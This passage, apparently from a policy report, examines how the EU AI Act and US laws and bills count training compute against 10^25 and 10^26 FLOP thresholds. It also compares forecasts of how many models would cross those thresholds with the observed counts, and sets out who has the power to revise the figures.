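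The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The European Commission has promised to review them when experience or technology requires it, but no revised version seems to have appeared in 2026. In late August 2026, the Commission's download page still gave 18 July 2025 as the publication date. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but it describes the same test for general-purpose models, so both dates are probably mistakes.

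### The hypothetical model under each rule

| Counting rule | Activities that count | Total (FLOP) | Threshold | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training alone | Pre-training | 6 × 10^25 | 10^26 | No |
| Executive Order 14110, ordinary reading | Pre-training, reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 | 10^26 | No |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, likely reading | Pre-training, reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 | 10^26 | No |
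| EU guidelines, private synthetic data | All three | 1.1 × 10^26 | 10^25 | Yes |

The EU has the broadest counting rule, but the rule makes no difference for this model because pre-training alone is six times the European threshold. It would matter for a model trained with a tenth of the compute. If that model used 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer would have to notify the Commission. If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, its compute would not count, so the total would fall to 9 × 10^24 and the presumption of systemic risk would not apply.

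### Pre-training alone, or everything?

Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at 1% of training compute in 2024. At that share, counting only pre-training changed the total by much less than the usual uncertainty in an estimate. Pre-training was also a single large run that developers planned in advance. A law that counted only that run would need no list of exceptions and would leave companies little to argue about.

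The argument for counting all compute is that developers use reinforcement learning and synthetic data to make models more capable, and lawmakers want the count to reflect capability. If only pre-training counted, two equally capable models could also fall on opposite sides of the threshold because their developers divided compute differently between pre-training and other work.

Erben and colleagues take a position between the two, recommending counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. They argue that the boundaries between training stages have blurred because developers update models frequently, train them on other models' output and use methods in which a model generates much of its own training material. They admit that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.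 Their evidence was also limited because, of the companies they name as having built reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training. They therefore relied partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

Counting pre-training alone is harder to justify as reinforcement learning grows, because the compute left out is no longer negligible. A developer that reported only pre-training would exceed the Commission's 30% margin of error once later training used more than 30% as much compute as pre-training. In the hypothetical model, later training uses 50% as much.

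Counting everything has also become harder. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating attempts, which is inference, and adjusting the parameters. Suppose the hypothetical model spent 2 × 10^25 of its 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning on generating attempts. Its total for pre-training and reinforcement learning would be 9 × 10^25 if the attempts count, but 7 × 10^25 if only the adjustments do. SB 53 refers to computing for reinforcement learning as a whole, which most naturally means both. Both also count under the EU's general rule, because they contribute to the model's capabilities.

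This dispute has less effect on the industry as a whole than on individual developers. The hypothetical model's full total is about 1.8 times its pre-training compute. At the fourfold annual growth mentioned earlier, the largest models would grow by that factor in about five months:

log₄(1.1 × 10^26 ÷ 6 × 10^25) × 12 months ≈ 5 months

Under a broad counting rule, frontier models would cross a threshold about five months sooner. For a developer close to the threshold, however, the rule can determine whether the law applies.

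### The 10^23 indicator

The EU also places lighter duties on developers of general-purpose models that do not pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties.

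The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform many different tasks. The Commission thought it impractical to list those tasks, so it chose an indicator that developers could check more easily. A model is likely to be general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

The figure comes from Recital 98, which refers to models with at least a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. At exactly a billion parameters, 10^23 FLOP corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens:

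10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

The Commission checked the figure against eight unnamed models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. Their estimated training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model with the most parameters had the lowest total because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens.

The Commission's consultation draft proposed 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its original examples were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. Orrick also notes that the draft created a legal presumption that a model above the threshold was general-purpose, whereas the final version calls the test an "indicative criterion".

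The 10^23 FLOP indicator allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech or only plays chess is not general-purpose, even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

The Commission counts fewer kinds of compute towards its 10^23 FLOP threshold than towards its systemic-risk threshold. The 10^23 count includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, so it excludes compute used to produce private synthetic data. A developer may therefore need two totals for the same model.

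### When another company modifies the model

Companies often take an existing model and train it further. Under the EU guidelines, a company that does this becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For Llama 3.1 405B, using Meta's figure for pre-training, the line is:

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

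To cross the threshold, a company would have to train the model on about 5.2 trillion more tokens, a third of the number Meta used. This would cost about $18 million at the rental prices assumed earlier. In 2024, fine-tuning typically took 1% of training compute, which here would be 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the amount needed to cross the threshold. In its FAQ, the European Commission accordingly expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

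The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same amount of text. Developers modifying large models would have crossed a fixed threshold first, even if they changed their models no more than developers modifying small ones.

Modifiers who don't know how much compute the original developer used, and cannot estimate it, must use the relevant legal threshold in place of the original total. Their cutoff is then a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, for other general-purpose models. This can be much stricter than the normal rule. A third of the hypothetical model's actual total is 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, eleven times the substitute figure, so its developer could spare modifiers the stricter cutoff by publishing the total.

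A company that becomes a provider in this way has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too. The company must notify the Commission and take on the same testing, security and risk-reduction duties as the original developer.

The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, but it cites no experiment to support a threshold of a third over a quarter or a half. A small amount of training can also greatly affect a model's safety, for example by weakening its refusals to help with dangerous requests. The Joint Research Centre's collection of studies, to which Erben and colleagues contributed, includes a framework for judging modified models by changes in their behaviour. This would measure the effect of a modification more directly, but every modifier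 would have to test its model to find out whether it had any duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now meet its criterion, which it describes as "primarily forward-looking".

The guidelines do not explain who would have to notify the Commission if a modification raised a model's total above 10^25 but used less than a third of the original compute.

SB 53 has no one-third rule or other numerical cut-off for modifiers. Its total includes the original training run and later changes to "a preceding foundation model". Under a literal reading, a company that made a modest but "material" change to another developer's frontier model would count as having trained a frontier model. The legislature may have meant only developers who continue their own earlier work, but the definition does not make this clear. SB 1047 avoided this problem by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning.

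### How accurate must the estimate be?

The EU's 30% margin of error applies to the developer's best judgement, and developers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. A developer must report its total to two significant figures when notifying the Commission. Neither Executive Order 14110 nor SB 53 sets a margin of error, so a developer with an estimate just below 10^26 has no official guidance on how sure it must be.

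The size of the total also matters above the European threshold. If a developer argues that its model is not among the most advanced, the Commission will consider how far the total exceeds 10^25. A model at 1.1 × 10^25 has a better chance of an exemption than one at 10^26.

Choosing the wrong formula can cause a larger error than the margin allows. The annex offers the short formula based on parameters and training tokens only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has one trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them on each token and learns from 20 trillion tokens:

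- All parameters: 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP
- Active parameters: 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The total based on all parameters is above both the American and the European thresholds, but the correct one is below both.

The short formula also becomes less accurate when a model trains on very long texts. The annex treats the formula as safe to use if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens the model reads at once, a test that any modern language model passes easily. *Scaling laws for neural language models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which the annex cites, sets a much stricter test by using the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, instead of the number of parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, which is not far above a twelfth of its longest input, about 10,900. For inputs of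 the maximum length, the formula leaves out a substantial amount of work, even though the model passes the Commission's version of the test.

The hardware method can overcount compute because training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. The Commission excludes this repeated work. If the software repeats the entire forward pass, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, so an estimate based on everything the chips did would be a third too high.

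Reinforcement learning adds another source of error because it involves generating text, during which chips usually achieve lower utilisation. For example, 20,000 H100s running for 30 days at 20% utilisation would perform about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that assumed the 40% it had achieved in pre-training would report twice as much. The guidelines allow developers to calculate each period separately and add the results, which avoids this error if they have measured utilisation for each period.

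One of the Commission's examples shows how inaccurate a hardware estimate can be. The annex estimates that a one-billion-parameter language model took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, based on 370,000 hours of H100 time and an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the short formula, using that much compute would have required about 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest dataset among the Commission's examples. Perhaps the utilisation was much lower, or the chips spent part of the time on other work, such as running a larger model to teach the small one. Either could put the true figure well outside a 30% margin.

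Number formats cause less trouble because the Commission counts every operation equally. The AI Act refers only to floating-point operations, while the American laws also include integer operations. This difference currently matters little because developers train large models mainly with floating-point arithmetic.

### When must a developer know?

Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that they will. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate the full total, including later stages, before pre-training begins, because they have allocated computing resources by then. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start before any training has taken place. Erben and colleagues similarly propose notification when developers commit resources to pre-training, but they want clearer guidance on how certain developers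 must be of crossing the threshold.

A developer whose estimate is below 10^25 FLOP must keep track of its actual and expected compute. This duty matters more as reinforcement learning grows, because a developer can decide to extend that stage after seeing early results. In the smaller version of the hypothetical model, with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, the developer would have to notify before pre-training if it had already planned the other two stages. If it decided on them later, the two-week notification period would start when it knew they would take the total above 10^25 FLOP.

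The notification must include the estimated total and an explanation of how the developer reached it. Developers submit it through EU SEND, a secure document service, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A developer that contests the presumption of systemic risk must comply with the extra duties while the Commission considers its argument. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to notify it.

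When these duties began on 2 August 2025, developers had two weeks to report large models that they were already training or planning to release in the EU. California has no equivalent deadline. SB 53 applies to a developer that has started to train a frontier model and has used, "or intends to use", enough compute to cross 10^26 FLOP. The developer must know its intended total when training starts but does not have to tell the state. If the hypothetical developer, at 9 × 10^25 FLOP under the likely reading, decided to add 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, it would become a frontier developer partway through the project. The public might not find out until it released the model.

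## How many models were forecast to cross the thresholds, and how many did?

In October 2023, a simple extrapolation from GPT-4 implied that the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would appear in about May 2024 if the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, or in March 2024 if it grew fivefold.

The crossing came in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names it as the first model in the organisation's database with an estimated total above 10^26. The simple extrapolation was therefore nine to eleven months too early. It was almost exactly right about the rate of growth, though. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3, a 22-fold increase in 23 months:

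22^(12/23) ≈ 5.0 times a year

The growth came in a single jump. The largest known model in between was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25. Smooth growth would have produced a 10^26 model in the spring of 2024, but nobody is known to have trained one then. Very large runs are rare, and each tends to require a new cluster. Grok 3 needed xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, which came online only in July 2024.

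Grok 3 was the first known model above the threshold, but no federal reporting duty applied when xAI released it, because President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 about four weeks earlier. xAI almost certainly began training it while the order was in force, since Epoch AI puts the length of recent training runs such as Grok 3's at 100 days. The order's reporting rules also covered planned training, so the government may well have received a confidential report on Grok 3.

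OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in the same month. It may have been the second model to cross, but only OpenAI knows how much compute its training used. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from the model's benchmark scores, but this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a total of 1.4 × 10^26 would not be surprising. The training cost also points to the higher figure. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of pre-training GPT-4.5 at around $200 million, which would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the rental prices assumed earlier.

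GPT-4 had already crossed the European threshold when negotiators chose it. Epoch AI lists four models from 2023 at or above 10^25: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. In December 2023, Hacker counted GPT-4, potentially Gemini, and one or two others, which was about right.

### Dividing a budget of compute

A regulator deciding how many staff to hire needs to know how many models will follow the first one. In April 2025 the researchers Kumar and Manning published a forecast of this for both thresholds, running to the end of 2028. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models and worked from the total amount of compute down to individual models:

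1. They projected how much compute the world would use for AI each year. Their median growth rate was 4.1 times a year.
2. They assigned 30% to 40% of it to training models that developers then release. The rest goes on other work, such as answering users.
3. They fixed the share of training compute that the largest run of the year would take.
4. They divided what remained among smaller runs, following the way developers had spread their compute across runs of different sizes in earlier years. Then they counted the runs above each threshold.

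Their figures for 2023 show why the fourth step matters. The models released that year took 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in total, and the largest took 5 × 10^25, or 37%. Models within one order of magnitude of the largest, built by a few companies, accounted for 90% of the total. Subtracting the largest leaves about 7 × 10^25 FLOP for the others in that group, enough for three models the size of GPT-4 or seven at exactly 10^25. The last 10% of the compute, about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would be enough for 135 models at 10^23.

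Growth of 4.1 times a year multiplies compute by about 17 over two years. If the shares stayed as they were in 2023, a cruder assumption than Kumar and Manning's, training in 2025 would use 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in total and the largest run would use 8.4 × 10^26. Another 1.2 × 10^27 would go to runs within a factor of ten of the largest. If those averaged 2.5 × 10^26 each, there would be about five of them, so about six models, including the largest, would cross the American threshold in 2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of that year was seven.

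| Threshold (FLOP) | Date | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | End of 2025 | 32 | 45 | 64 |
| 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| 10^26 | End of 2025 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |

These are running totals, and they grow faster over time. The median forecast has about 15 models a year crossing 10^25 from 2023 to 2025, and then 40 a year until the end of 2028. At 10^26, it goes from seven models in total to about 25 new ones a year. As the largest training runs grow, a fixed threshold falls closer to the middle of the distribution, where there are more models. Kumar and Manning found a much steadier yearly number for thresholds that move with the largest run.

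### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI published its own forecast on 30 May 2025, about a month later. It started from the number of models, which Kumar and Manning's method calculates as a result. Epoch AI's researchers projected the size of each year's largest run and how many notable models developers would release, then drew that many models at random from the historical distribution of sizes.

The size of the largest run is the cost of the cluster, times the speed that a dollar of hardware buys, times the length of the run. Grok 3 makes a good check. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster cost $4 billion and that an H100, with its share of servers and networking, cost $24,000 to $48,000. At the midpoint of $36,000, that is about 111,000 chips. Running for 100 days at half their 16-bit peak, they would perform:

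111,000 × (495 × 10^12) × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP

The estimate for Grok 3 is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Its agreement with the forecast is limited evidence that the forecast is accurate, because Epoch AI chose its starting values partly to fit that run. The forecast combines three trends: spending on the largest cluster had been tripling every year, price-performance had been improving by a factor of 1.3 a year, and training runs had been getting about 13% longer each year. Together these multiply training compute by about 4.4 a year, close to the historical trend of 4.6. Most of the growth comes from spending, so most of the uncertainty is about whether investors will keep paying.

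Epoch AI therefore made three scenarios. The median scenario assumes past trends continue, while the other two are meant as plausible extremes. The table gives the main assumptions and the results for 10^26. "Near the largest run" means using more than a tenth of that run's compute.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
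| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26, start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10^26, start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building and then stop spending more. In the aggressive one, they expect AI to automate much of the economy within a decade. The researchers first assumed spending of $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one, then cut both figures because they implied too much electricity demand in 2030. Even after the cut, the aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts for training alone, while the researchers expected roughly 100 to be available for all AI datacenters. They call the scenario plausible but unlikely, which seems to overstate its chances.

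Epoch AI's median forecast is 10 models at the start of 2026, 80 at the start of 2028 and 235 at the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning's median reaches 81 at the end of 2028, about a year later. Under either forecast, a regulator staffed for a handful of models would have to deal with dozens within three or four years. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to expand their capacity or raise the threshold over time.

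The number of models above a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, had already grown in a similar way. GPT-3, a landmark model, used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. By July 2025, when the European Commission adopted 10^23 as its indicator for general-purpose models, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level and another 126 that might be, according to the technology news site The Stack. The median forecast for 10^26 FLOP shows about the same growth over five years, from Grok 3 in 2025 to 235 models in 2030.

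### How far to trust the method

Epoch AI backtested a simplified version of its approach, which extrapolated the trend in compute directly instead of building it up from investment. The researchers fitted this version to models released up to 2022, then predicted how many models released in 2024 would exceed each of four high thresholds. The predictions were off by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error rose to 8.5 models.

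That is a good result for thresholds that dozens of models have crossed. But the forecast for a new threshold may be only ten models, and an error of five would be half of that. The test also covered years when bigger budgets usually meant bigger training runs, so it could not show how accurate the forecasts would be if developers started to use their compute differently.

In Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis, the forecast number of models above 10^26 depends in the first years mostly on how many developers train models close to the size of the largest run. By 2030 that hardly matters, because 10^26 will be far below the frontier, and the count depends more on the total number of models released. Using the distribution of model sizes from one unusual year instead of another can also change the counts by a factor of two.

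Both forecasts share the database's selection bias. A model counts as notable if it is highly cited, expensive, widely used, historically significant or the best at something. Nearly every frontier model qualifies immediately, but most ordinary models well below the frontier do not, however much compute they used. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23. It considered 156 of them notable, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate. Counting only those 84 would have understated the total by a factor of nearly four.

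For the 10^26 threshold, this bias is small at first and grows every year. It is more serious for the European threshold of 10^25. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.1 times a year from Grok 3, they will reach about 10^29 by the end of 2028, four orders of magnitude above the European threshold. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 165 models counts only notable ones. The number European officials would have to consider could be several times higher, and many of those models would be unremarkable products from little-known companies.

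Neither forecast can include a model that its developer never reveals.

### The score at 10^25

Epoch AI's public list has 33 models estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that the researchers think are below that threshold but might not be. The newest entries date from around the middle of 2025. Kumar and Manning's first forecast is for the end of 2025, and the count had already passed the bottom of their range for that date.

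The list's growth suggests that the median forecast was good too. The list gained about 29 models in the 18 months after the start of 2024. At that rate, it would gain nearly ten more in the next six months and reach about 43 by the end of 2025, compared with the forecast of 45. If some of the 22 doubtful models belong above the threshold, the total would be higher but probably still within the forecast range.

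Epoch AI gives its highest confidence grade to its estimates for only nine of the 33 models. It rates 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative ones have no figure and are on the list because they performed better than a model above the threshold, or because their developer had plenty of chips. OpenAI's video generator Sora is on the list because it outperformed a Meta model that had used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP.

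Six more models are at or just above the threshold, at 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25, so a small error in the estimates could remove them from the count. Inflection-2.5 is the most doubtful. Its developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, below the threshold. Epoch AI still lists it at 10^25, reasoning that it must have used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor.

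Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, the researchers fit a curve of score against compute using models whose compute they know. They use these curves to convert a new model's scores into compute estimates, then take the median. To test the method, they held back some models with known compute and estimated it from their scores. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold, but the true total was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6.

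So 33 is a fair estimate with a wide margin, and the forecast of 45 cannot be scored more precisely than "about right".

### The score at 10^26

The forecasts for models above 10^26 FLOP look too high. By mid-2025, public evidence supported one to three such models. Grok 3 is the only clear case. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but calls the figure speculative and says the true total was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 is the third candidate. xAI released Grok 4 in July, and Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for it, but Epoch AI's rule counts it as a separate model only if xAI pre-trained it from scratch.

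So at most four models had crossed the thresholds, compared with median forecasts for the end of the year of seven from Kumar and Manning and ten from Epoch AI. Later releases may have raised the total, but Crowell & Moring still described it as a handful in July 2026. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the count would by then have been rising from 10 to 30.

Comparison with the lower threshold makes the shortfall clearer. By July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4, about 15 of the models on Epoch AI's list of those above 10^25 had been released. In July 2026, 17 months after Grok 3, there were a handful above 10^26. Secrecy explains some of the difference, but probably not all.

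The forecasts were fairly close on both the size of the largest training run and the number of models near it. The crude version of Kumar and Manning's calculation put the largest run of 2025 at 8.4 × 10^26, and Grok 4 came to 60% of that, which is close by the standards of this subject. Epoch AI's median scenario implies six or seven models in 2025 with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Epoch AI's list has five models from the first half of 2025 with more than a tenth of Grok 3's compute: Grok 3 itself, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training.

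But three of the five have estimates between 5 × 10^25 and 6.4 × 10^25, which puts them near the frontier but below 10^26. The forecast would look excellent if the threshold had been 5 × 10^25. The number of models above a new threshold depends on exactly how much compute a few models use, which nobody can predict well.

Kumar and Manning's assumption that 30% to 40% of compute goes to training released models may also have been too high. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of the company's finances, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Pre-training GPT-4.5 took 4% of that at a cost of $200 million, or would have taken just under 10% at the figure approaching $500 million that Epoch AI also mentions. OpenAI trained other models that year, and other companies may divide their compute differently. Still, most of OpenAI's research compute evidently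 went to experiments, and the $5 billion doesn't include the compute used to answer users.

Companies had enough chips to train models at this level. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 33,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation, less than a tenth of that stock. OpenAI could have crossed the threshold several times in 2025, but it had found better uses for its compute. GPT-5, its flagship model that summer, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, or under 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

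Epoch AI had forecast that the first models above 10^27 would appear about a year after the first ones above 10^26, which would have been early 2026. In late 2025, Josh You told Transformer that a run of that size would need at least 200,000 chips, probably more, and that he did not expect a new one until 2027. Some people had suggested that xAI had already completed one, but Transformer doubted the claim.

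### Counted models and regulated models

Some factors make a count of models above 10^25 FLOP higher than the number of models the AI Act regulates, and others make it lower.

The Act covers models that developers place on the European market. Four of the 33 on Epoch AI's list come from Chinese companies and one from Aramco, the Saudi oil company. A developer that never offers its model in Europe has no duties there, however much compute the model took.

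The unit of counting also differs. Epoch AI counts training runs in its forecast, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, are one entry. But its list of 33 has separate entries for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, although Epoch AI says o1 and o3 were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If OpenAI built them on GPT-4o, the three entries are one model under the European Commission's guidelines.

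Other differences raise the European number. The Commission counts private synthetic data, which outside estimates usually miss, so a model that Epoch AI puts at 9 × 10^24 could be above the legal threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25. The official number can also fall, because a developer above the threshold can argue for an exemption. Under Article 52, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after a refusal.

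Developers whose models were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to The Stack. Every released model on Epoch AI's list came out before August 2025, so most of the 33 models that best support the forecast are not yet fully subject to the Act.

In the United States, no developer had to comply with a rule based on the 10^26 threshold between the order's revocation in January 2025 and 1 January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 all came out during that period.

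SB 53 also makes the number of models less important than the number of developers. Training one model above 10^26 makes a company a frontier developer, and each further model mostly adds another release report. The same is true to a lesser degree in Europe, where a company can reuse much of its testing and security work. The 33 models above 10^25 came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Getting to know 12 companies well is more manageable for a regulator than examining 165 unrelated models. Epoch AI listed a forecast of developers among its priorities for future work, and that forecast would probably be more useful to a regulator than the forecast of models.

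### Why 2026 is hard to score

Epoch AI's summary of its main findings links to survey data from July 2026, when Grok 4 was a year old, but still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Epoch also reports that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run by July 2026 would have used around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Companies may have trained bigger models without disclosing the compute they used, in which case the largest known training run is not the largest. The other explanation, that nobody trained anything bigger, is hard to believe given the available hardware. The page lists the Anthropic-Amazon datacenter at New Carlisle as having the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in just over four days and 10^27 in six weeks.

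Companies used to disclose more. Inflection announced its compute total in a blog post, and Meta published everything needed to calculate one for Llama 3.1 405B. But OpenAI has never given a figure for GPT-4, so Epoch AI estimated it from reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, coverage is limited by what companies, laboratories and researchers make public.

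Estimating training compute from benchmark scores, the fallback method, has also become less useful at the time it is most needed. Epoch AI does not apply it to reasoning models, which score higher than their training compute would suggest because they work through a problem at length before answering. It also avoided the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was newer than the models used to fit the curves. Because training methods keep improving, the curves overestimate the compute of newer models. By 2026 both problems affected almost every model relevant to the count.

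It may never be possible to check properly the forecast of about 30 models by the start of 2027. If Epoch AI's public list shows eight, the true total could be eight, or 30 with 22 undisclosed.

Governments have better figures, but the European Commission receives developers' compute totals through a confidential system. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of the models that pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The list would show which models Europe regulates, but it would not have to include their training compute, so it would be little help in counting how many had crossed 10^26.

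California's SB 53 may unintentionally provide a better clue. It requires a release report only for models above 10^26, so a developer that publishes one and says the law requires it reveals that its model is above the threshold, even though the law does not require developers to publish a compute total.

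## Who can change the number, and has anyone done so?

As far as public records show, nobody had changed either threshold by December 2026. The European figure is still 10^25 operations and the American one 10^26, although the largest known training run is now more than twenty times the size of GPT-4's. Most of the laws' drafters expected the numbers to become outdated and gave someone the power to revise them, but they disagreed about who should have that power and how much freedom it should allow.

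| Law or bill | Who decides | Direction | How often | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Secretary of Commerce | Either | "As needed on a regular basis" | Consultation with other departments |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | Either | By January 2027, then yearly | Approval by a new board |
| AI Diffusion Framework (withdrawn) | Bureau of Industry and Security | Either | No schedule | None outside the executive branch |
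| EU AI Act | European Commission | Either | When necessary | Parliament or Council can block |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, advised by a state department | Either | Advice every year | Ordinary lawmaking |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Review at least every two years | Public comment, 180 days' notice |

### The American clauses

Executive Order 14110 gave the most discretion to change the thresholds. The Secretary of Commerce could have replaced the interim thresholds in section 4.2(b) by raising or lowering any of the figures, or by choosing a measure other than compute. The Secretary had to consult other departments but did not need their consent. The Commerce Department did not use this discretion, and its proposed rule of September 2024 kept both 10^26 and the cluster figure.

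SB 1047 would have fixed the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP only until January 2027. After that, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset it every year by regulation, along with the separate threshold for fine-tuned models, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each change. The agency could not have lowered the $100 million cost test, which limited its power more than the board did. Lowering the compute threshold below about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount that $100 million buys, would have covered almost no additional developers.

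The AI Diffusion Framework was an export rule, so the Bureau of Industry and Security could have amended it by issuing another rule. American export-control law exempts such rules from the usual requirement to take public comments first. The framework also did not cover closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so its reach would have shrunk as open-weight models improved, even if the bureau had never changed the number.

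SB 53 leaves changes to the threshold to California's legislature, which must pass a new statute to make them. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. It must also follow any federal definition that suits the law's purpose. The department will probably keep a compute threshold and debate only its level, because few other measures satisfy all three preferences.

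New York's RAISE Act also sets the number in the statute. Legislators replaced the act's spending test within a year, which showed that they can rewrite such a definition quickly, but they did not change the 10^26 threshold.

### A power to raise but not to lower

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could increase the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. Section 3(f) of the U.S. House text would require the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusion with reasons. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would apply only to duties that arise later.

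The Under Secretary can only raise the threshold, which does not fit well with the section's criteria. They require the Under Secretary to aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. But if better algorithms made a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP dangerous, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it, and Congress would have to pass another law.

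The bill is also unclear about whether a later official could partly undo an increase. Suppose one Under Secretary raises the threshold to 10^27 and the next wants to lower it to 5 × 10^26. The new figure would be lower than the current threshold but still higher than the one in the statute, so a lawyer could argue it either way. The bill also has a drafting error. Section 3(f) refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", but section 2 has numbered paragraphs and no subsection (l). The reference is probably to the twelfth paragraph, which defines a frontier model, because l is the twelfth letter.

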